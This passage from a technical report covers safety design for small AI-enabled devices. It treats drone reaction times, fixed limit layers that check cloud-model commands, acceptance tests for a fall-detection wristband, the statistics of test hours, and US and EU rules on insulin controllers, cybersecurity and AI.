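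At that speed, an extra delay of 0.3 seconds would have used up the whole 0.42 metres. No person could confirm the decision in that time, but a nearby computer might over a good link. In *NanoCockpit*, Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2026) measured 30 milliseconds from picture to command when the network ran on board the same kind of drone, and 137 to 169 milliseconds when it ran on a remote computer over Wi-Fi. At 1.41 m/s, the drone would travel another 15 to 20 centimetres in the extra time. They also found that congestion made the Wi-Fi delays unpredictable. A delay of half a second would cause a collision.

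Other results in the same paper show how much time a drone can lose between the network and the motors. The paper lists an obstacle-avoidance system whose network could run 63 times a second but which acted only five times a second, because steps such as taking the picture and running the network did not overlap well. At that rate, a drone moving at 3 m/s flies 60 centimetres between decisions, compared with 10 centimetres at 30 decisions a second. With the paper's software, which overlaps the steps, a drone at 3 m/s stopped at an acceptable distance from an obstacle in 60% of runs, which is far too unreliable for flying at that speed near anything fragile.

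Faster computing soon stops raising a drone's safe speed. A larger drone in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) takes 13.65 milliseconds to process its radar data on a Raspberry Pi, a median of 61 milliseconds to decide and 330 to get out of the way, or about 0.4 seconds in total. An object approaching at 5 m/s covers two metres in that time, and cutting the radar processing time to zero would save only 7 centimetres. A sensor with a longer range or a more agile drone would do more to raise the safe speed.

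For a small drone, weight is a tighter limit than electrical power. According to the review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026), adding a board with a GAP8 processor to the Crazyflie drone raises its electrical power use by only about 1.5%, but the board's 4.4 grams shorten a flight from about 440 seconds to 340. A second processor for a backup controller would shorten flights further.

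Better sensors can also depend on a heavier computer. *Saranga* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone 16 centimetres across that finds obstacles by ultrasound, using sensors that draw only 1.2 milliwatts. It flies at up to 2 m/s in darkness and fog, and its success rate indoors ranged from 70% on a mixed course to 100% in low light. But the drone weighs 460 grams and processes the echoes on a small Linux computer. At 2 m/s it carries about 34 times the impact energy of the Crazyflie at 1.41 m/s (0.92 joules against 0.027). Keeping a device light limits the damage it can do, even when all its software has failed.

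The Crazyflie's microcontroller, which has 192 KB of SRAM, normally handles basic flight control, but it can also run a simple backup for avoiding obstacles. In *An Efficient Ground-aerial Transportation System for Pest Control* (2025), a drone reads one row of eight distances from a depth sensor, builds a small map with a range of four metres and plans a path around obstacles, all on that microcontroller. It makes a new map from each reading and keeps no history, so old mistakes cannot persist. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Misyats, Harms and colleagues, 2025) adds an obstacle filter to a widely used autopilot. The filter corrects the accelerations that the normal controller requests, using only distances measured on board. Neither design depends on a neural network to recognise obstacles.

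Hovering is a reasonable short-term safe state for a small drone indoors, but it drains the battery and does not protect the drone from an approaching object. A drone that loses its camera or its link should hover briefly, then land slowly while it still has enough energy.

### A machine that a cloud model directs

Language models can plan and choose among many possible actions, but they do not fit on most microcontrollers. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, June 2026) proposes a design in which a cloud model makes the complex decisions and a microcontroller costing $2 to $10 carries them out. The microcontroller handles simple reflexes itself, such as stopping a motor that vibrates too much, which Rüb and Gerhards expect to take less than a millisecond. A fixed layer without AI checks every action before it is carried out, so that a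 command cannot overheat a boiler or move a robot arm out of bounds.

The paper presents a design and states that it has no measurements. It leaves testing of the fixed layer to later work. It gives the delay to the cloud as 100 to 500 milliseconds in one place and 100 to 1,000 milliseconds in another, and does not report measuring either.

One of their examples is a field where cheap devices measure soil moisture and control valves. Suppose the fixed layer allows any command that opens a valve for up to ten minutes, and the cloud model misreads a weather report and sends that command every quarter of an hour. Each command passes the check, so the valve is open for 16 hours a day. A daily limit of, say, 60 minutes would prevent this, but the layer must store the day's total where a reset cannot erase it.

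The layer can't check whether a permitted command makes sense. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that the same command can have different consequences in different situations, and that controlling a device well doesn't show that its goal was appropriate. Opening the valve for ten minutes may be harmless on most days but ruin the crop if it was sprayed the day before. Someone who steals the cloud account can also send any permitted command, so the designer should choose limits that keep the results acceptable even if every permitted command arrives at the worst moment.

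Commands should also expire. If the cloud sends a gripper a command to close and it arrives four seconds late, a hand may be in the way. Each command can carry a time after which the device ignores it, but this requires a trustworthy clock. A device without one can send a random number with each request and accept only a reply that contains the number and arrives within a second.

The nearest measurements come from a simulation in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which separated a robot's AI planner from a layer that checks its actions, monitors them as they run and can stop or reverse them. Over 1,000 random trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, robots without the layer always carried on unsafely, while those with it did so in 22.2% of cases. Several competing designs checked commands beforehand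 equally well but detected none of the problems that arose after an action had begun. A fixed layer on a microcontroller therefore needs to keep reading its sensors while the machine moves, and even then the designer should expect it to miss some failures.

Rüb and Gerhards write that a device without its connection keeps only its basic automatic safety responses. That is acceptable for an irrigation valve, which can follow a local moisture rule for days. But stopping may be dangerous for a machine that is holding something heavy or hot, so its designer needs to include a local program that can put the load down.

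### Local control, remote control and confirmation

The first position on autonomy is that local decisions are safer because they can still be made when the link is lost. The three cases partly support this. The Pod can adjust doses when the phone is out of range, and a drone with 0.3 seconds to spare cannot rely on Wi-Fi. The Eight Sleep outage showed that even a simple product can fail if it has no local control. But a local decision can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the link. A false glucose reading can lead to a wrong dose whether the algorithm runs on the Pod or in a data centre, and a data centre could at least compare the reading with months of the wearer's history.

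A larger remote model can also be more accurate, even when it is slower. Cereda and colleagues had the drone stay 1.5 metres in front of a walking person. A remote network seven times as large as the one on board reduced the position error by 19%, from 0.80 metres to 0.65, although its answers arrived more than 100 milliseconds later. With another half second of delay, it still did as well as the on-board network. Following a person at walking pace tolerates delay that avoiding an obstacle does not, so the same drone may do better to make the first decision remotely and the second on board.

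This favours the second position, that complex decisions belong on servers and the device should keep only its reflexes. That division works for the valve, and for a drone that receives its route from a server and avoids obstacles alone. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) describes a Crazyflie that receives its velocity commands, even those for avoiding obstacles, from a PC every 100 milliseconds. This is convenient for testing an algorithm in a laboratory, but a product built this way would have no protection against collisions if the radio failed.

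Insulin dosing does not fit the second position. The dose is a complex decision, and with five minutes between doses a server would nearly always answer in time. The reason to keep the algorithm on the Pod is availability. At the failure rates assumed earlier, the route through a phone, a home connection and the cloud would leave the wearer without automated dosing for almost six days a year. A designer should therefore compare the time to harm with both the server's response time and the likely length of the longest outage.

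The third position is that a person should confirm any action that can't be undone. A delivered dose of insulin can't be undone, but the Pod recalculates the dose 288 times a day, including at night. A wearer who had to confirm each dose would soon approve them without looking, or lose sleep. In practice, the system makes small adjustments on its own within limits, and in Omnipod's example the wearer starts the larger doses, which supply about half the insulin.

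A person cannot confirm each of the drone's manoeuvres in time, although a collision may be irreversible. They can, however, decide beforehand where the drone may fly and how fast. Lowering the speed from 3 m/s to 1 m/s triples the time to react and cuts the impact energy by a factor of nine. Confirmation works well for the machine that a cloud model directs, as long as the machine can wait safely. It should cover only the few actions that are hard to reverse, such as draining a tank, because people stop reading requests that arrive every few minutes.

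### Small fixed models and better chips

Some people find the limits of small devices reassuring, for reasons that are each partly true: a model on a microcontroller can do very little, its weights don't change, and an engineer can check it more easily than a large model. But each of these depends on more than the model's size.

A model's effects depend on what the designer connects to its outputs. The wristband's network has two outputs, "fall" and "no fall". If the "fall" output unlocked the front door for an ambulance crew, a false alarm from the same 208 KB of weights could let in a burglar. Fixed weights keep a model as the designer tested it, but it can still become less accurate if its input data drift.

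Checking becomes easier only for very small programs. A controller with two 8-bit inputs has 65,536 possible input combinations, and a device that takes 50 milliseconds for each can test them all in 55 minutes. With three inputs the test takes almost ten days, and with four it takes nearly seven years. The quarter-width MobileNet has 27,648 inputs. A PC is much faster than the device, but no computer can test every possible picture, so even a 208 KB neural network needs statistical tests, as larger ones do. Jäger and colleagues make a similar distinction between classical controllers, which come with proofs and tend to be cautious, and learned ones, which perform better but lack proofs. The part of a small device that is easy to verify is usually the limit, the brake or the backup rule. The network is less accurate than a larger one and has less room for methods that detect unfamiliar input.

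Better chips will weaken the argument further. The GAP9 performs up to 220 billion operations a second on less than 100 milliwatts, according to *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026). That is about ten times the advertised speed of its predecessor, the GAP8. Ngo has already run a language model on a microcontroller, though it can only generate children's stories. Rüb and Gerhards expect future microcontrollers with NPUs to run small language models and take over some decisions from the cloud.

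In one design, the device holds a list that matches requests such as "turn on the light" to pieces of code. A language model can combine the items on such a list in ways nobody tested. A designer who had relied on the chip being too small for such a model would lose that protection if one were added, perhaps by a software update to a device already in somebody's home. Writing the limits into code from the start avoids this, because a cap on the hourly dose or the daily watering time applies whichever model sends the request.

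Better chips also have room for safeguards. Three copies of the wristband's model, a second controller and a few dozen simple rules would take up well under half of the STM32N6's 4.2 MB of working memory. Whether a new chip makes a device safer depends on how the designer divides its memory between the model and the code that limits the model's actions.

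## Show that the device is fit for the job

Fixed limits, watchdogs and fallbacks protect people only if they still work on the finished device when the battery is low, the room is cold and the radio is busy. The designer can check this with acceptance tests whose pass marks the team writes down before seeing any results. These tests can all miss rare harms, so the designer also has to work out how many hours of testing a safety claim needs and which rules apply.

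### Run eight tests in order

The table lists tests for the wristband that calls for help after a fall. The tester simulates a fall by replaying recorded movements that the band normally recognises as one. Another device would need its own pass marks.

| Test | What to measure | The band fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything running at once | Longest time from fall to buzz | Any buzz comes after more than 5 seconds |
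| 2. Eight weeks of use | Lowest free memory each day | Free memory is still falling after the first week, or the band restarts by itself |
| 3. Battery running empty | Time from first warning to shutdown | It is under 12 hours, or the final message does not go out |
| 4. Lowest rated temperature | Lowest supply voltage during an alarm | The band resets or the alarm fails |
| 5. No link for a minute, then a week | Falls detected, records kept, extra energy used | It misses a replayed fall, loses a record, or does not warn the wearer within 10 minutes |
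| 6. An hour of radio flooding | Falls detected and average power | It misses a replayed fall or exceeds its power budget |
| 7. Power cuts during an update | Which model runs afterwards | It runs anything except the complete old or the complete new model |
| 8. Return from fallback | Time to return, and every action on the way | It acts on an old command or keeps switching back and forth |

In the response test, even a band that works properly can take just over three seconds to buzz. It may have to wait one second for the next run and up to two more for a second detection, and the run itself takes 0.05 seconds. The tester should time the buzz with an outside instrument, because an overloaded program may also record its own times late. If none of 300 falls produces a late buzz, the true share of late buzzes is likely below about 1%, by the 3/n rule.

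Memory faults can take weeks to appear. A program that loses 16 bytes of memory at each alarm, raises 86 alarms a day and starts with 20 KB free will run out on the fifteenth day, so it would not crash in a one-week test. The test lasts eight weeks because many programs count milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. A program that compares times carelessly can hang then. The tester can also start the counter a few minutes before its limit and see the result the same day.

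The tester should use a worn cell for the battery test. A cell's voltage recovers a little when the load stops, so a band that switches on and off at the same voltage will repeatedly restart and shut down, perhaps while writing to flash. The band should need a clearly higher voltage to start than the one at which it switches off.

The motor and the radio should run together in the cold test. At an internal resistance of 10 ohms, the motor's 40 milliamperes and a radio's 120 milliamperes lower the battery's voltage from 3.7 volts to 2.1, while the radio alone lowers it only to 2.5. With a brown-out detector set at 2.4 volts, the band would reset if it buzzed and called for help at the same time, but not if it did one after the other.

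Cutting the link for a minute tests whether the band loses or repeats an alarm it was sending at that moment. Cutting it for a week tests the battery and the clock. A band that tries to reconnect every minute, at 0.23 joules per attempt, uses about 2,300 joules in a week, nearly all the energy in its battery. A band that slows to one attempt an hour uses 39 joules. The band's clock may also be wrong by a minute by the end of the week.

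Switching the radio off during the flood helps only if the pauses are long. The ESP32 board that Ieropoulos and colleagues attacked drew 0.93 watts with its detector running. At that power, listening for ten seconds every ten minutes averages 15.5 milliwatts, more than three times the most the wristband can draw if its battery is to last seven days. Listening for ten seconds every hour averages 2.6 milliwatts, which a new battery can only just supply.

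Random power cuts are a poor test of an update. Sending the model takes about 21 seconds, but writing the marker that selects it may take a millisecond, and 300 random cuts have roughly a 1 in 70 chance of hitting that millisecond. The tester should have the program raise a pin just before the write and cut the power at many slightly different delays after that signal.

For the last test, the tester restores the link for two seconds at a time, or lets a disconnected sensor send one good reading before cutting it off again. The device usually won't switch back and forth if it must receive several valid readings in a row before returning to normal.

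### Work out how many test hours a claim needs

If failures come at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a test would finish without a failure only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that a wristband silently stops monitoring less than once per year (8,760 hours) of wear. The test needs 3 × 8,760 = 26,280 hours without a failure, in total across all the bands. This would take 11 days with 100 bands, or about 55 days with 20. The longer test is better because each band runs past the point where its millisecond counter returns to zero. If one band fails, the bound rises to 4.7/T and the test needs about 41,600 hours. If the team fixes the fault, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because they came from different software.

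This method is impractical for rare harms. To support a claim of at most one deadly failure in 10 million hours, the manufacturer would need to run the bands for 30 million hours without one, which would take 1,000 bands 3.4 years. An update during that time could introduce a new fault. Even if the test found no deadly failures, a million bands in use could still have up to about 880 a year. The hours also count only if they resemble real use, such as in a shower or under a pillow, so time on a laboratory shelf is not enough.

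Engineers can support a stronger safety claim by testing the model and the code that limits its braking separately. Suppose the treadmill's model issues a request for a dangerous stop at most once in 1,000 hours, and the limiting code lets through at most one such request in 10,000. The first bound takes 3,000 failure-free hours to support. The second takes 30,000 dangerous requests, all blocked, which a test program can send in just over eight hours at one a second. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one dangerous stop in 10 million hours, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

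The multiplication assumes that the two parts fail independently. Testing each part separately cannot show this, however long the tests run. If the model and the limit share a chip, one dip in the supply voltage could corrupt both. Putting the limit on a second chip, or repeating the limit test while the voltage drops, makes the assumption easier to defend.

### US rules for automated insulin dosing

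Regulators partly make up for what testing misses by having manufacturers keep collecting data after the sale. The US rule for insulin controllers, section 862.1356 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the FDA to require this to detect rare harms. Tandem asked for this device category in July 2019 for its Control-IQ software, and the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added it to the code, effective 14 March 2022. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under it in 2025.

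The rule also contains requirements, known as special controls, that correspond closely to several of the tests above:

- **Lost link:** the manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when the connection breaks and when it returns. Its tests must include commands, blockages and faults that occur during the gap.
- **Bad data:** the controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds.
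- **Battery:** the controller and the connected devices must share information such as battery level, remaining insulin and errors.
- **Updates:** the design must include a safe way to update the software.
- **Records:** the controller's log must also include each command it issues and each confirmation it receives.

The rule gives almost no numbers. It calls for data and strategies that are appropriate "as determined by FDA", so the agency decides case by case how long a test must last or how many patients a study needs. The rule applies to any controller that calculates doses, with or without machine learning.

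### Where wellness ends and medicine begins

Most wearables never go through such a review. *General Wellness* (2026), FDA guidance dated 6 January, states that the agency does not intend to enforce medical device requirements on low-risk products meant only for general wellness. Products that pierce the skin, are implanted or use a risky technology such as a laser do not count as low risk.

Under the guidance, sensors that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen through the skin can also count as wellness products if the manufacturer does not offer them for diagnosis or treatment, or as a substitute for an authorised device, and if they do not prompt a particular medical action. Readings that look like clinical values need validation. Such a product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the usual range for wellness, but it may not name a disease, call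 the reading abnormal or keep sending alerts to manage a condition.

The same sensor and model can therefore count as a wellness product or a medical device, depending on what the manufacturer claims. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, over a feature that estimated blood pressure each day. The National Law Review reports that the agency objected partly to the description of the insights as "medical grade". The watch that shows a runner's pulse is a wellness product, but it would probably become a medical device if it said that the pulse pointed to a heart condition.

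The wellness label gives buyers no evidence of accuracy, as the guidance makes clear. A wellness sensor also cannot normally supply data to an insulin controller, which needs a cleared sensor.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the European Union that can connect to a device or network. This includes most of the products described here, but medical devices fall under their own law. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited weakness or a severe security incident has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that these duties also cover products already on the market. If attackers were draining wristbands'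 batteries by flooding them with traffic, the manufacturer would probably have to report it.

Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The European Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. Manufacturers will have to protect a product's essential functions against attacks such as flooding, and fix weaknesses with security updates, usually for at least five years. A connected device in Bormann's upgrade class F0, which nobody can update, will therefore be hard to justify. A designer choosing a chip now should leave enough flash for the model and five years of fixes.

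### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These duties were to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. Duties for a list of sensitive uses, including remote face identification and emotion recognition, now start on 2 December 2027. A wristband that infers its wearer's mood from their pulse would normally be covered. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates.

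The postponement left the logging and oversight duties unchanged. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The wristband's hourly summaries fill 64 KB in 170 days, about two weeks short of six months. The designer needs a slightly larger log, an external flash chip or a regular upload to the phone.

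Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state. These measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy, so a person need not confirm every decision. The airbag belt, for example, can have an off switch, and someone can review each inflation afterwards.

The July law also narrows what counts as high-risk. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside check required only because of a product's radio signals does not make the product high-risk. This matters for small devices because nearly all of them have a radio. For robot arms and other machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

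Medical devices may follow a similar path. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard explains that a Commission proposal of December 2025 would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific ones later. The European Parliament plans to vote on the wider reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Designers of AI medical devices should plan for the 2028 date until that reform becomes law.

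One transitional provision could discourage improvements. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A manufacturer whose fall detector has drifted might hesitate to replace the neural network, in case the change counts as significant. Security fixes and small threshold adjustments are less likely to count.

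### Functional safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on an automatic system, such as a brake or a cut-off, working when needed. The general standard, IEC 61508, sets target failure rates, which for functions in continuous use range from under one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at the lowest level to under one in 100 million at the highest. By the 3/T rule, supporting the highest level by testing alone would take 300 million hours, so the standard also relies on rules for how engineers design and check the system. Many of those checks assume that an engineer can trace each requirement to a piece of code, which is hard with a neural network's weights.

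Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are working on this problem. Their 2024 technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives guidance but contains no mandatory requirements, according to the testing company Nemko. Its planned successor is a series of specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It also includes details on machine learning. The treadmill's fixed braking limit is an example of a conventional safety function around an AI system.

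The series was still unfinished in spring 2026. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC, 2026). Carmakers have had their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. The European Commission reports that the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for AI Act standards, which is one reason for the postponed dates. For now, a designer who puts a neural network inside a safety function has no finished general standard to follow for the network, but can follow IEC 61508 for a conventional limit around it.

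### Energy, memory and offline behaviour

The rules touch on all three of these subjects but leave the important numbers to the manufacturer.

| Subject | What the rules contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Insulin controllers share battery levels; instructions for high-risk AI state its expected lifetime | How long a battery must last and how early it must warn |
| Memory | Instructions for high-risk AI state the hardware it needs; providers keep logs for six months | How much memory must stay free and what happens when it runs out |
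| Offline behaviour | Insulin treatment stays safe without a link; the AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust | How long a device must manage alone and which functions must remain |

Offline requirements are clearest for insulin dosing and much weaker for household products. None of these rules clearly requires the maker of a heated bed to let its owner turn the heat down when a data centre fails. A care home that buys wristbands can write the missing numbers into the contract, such as 12 hours' warning before the battery runs out and a week of fall detection without a connection.
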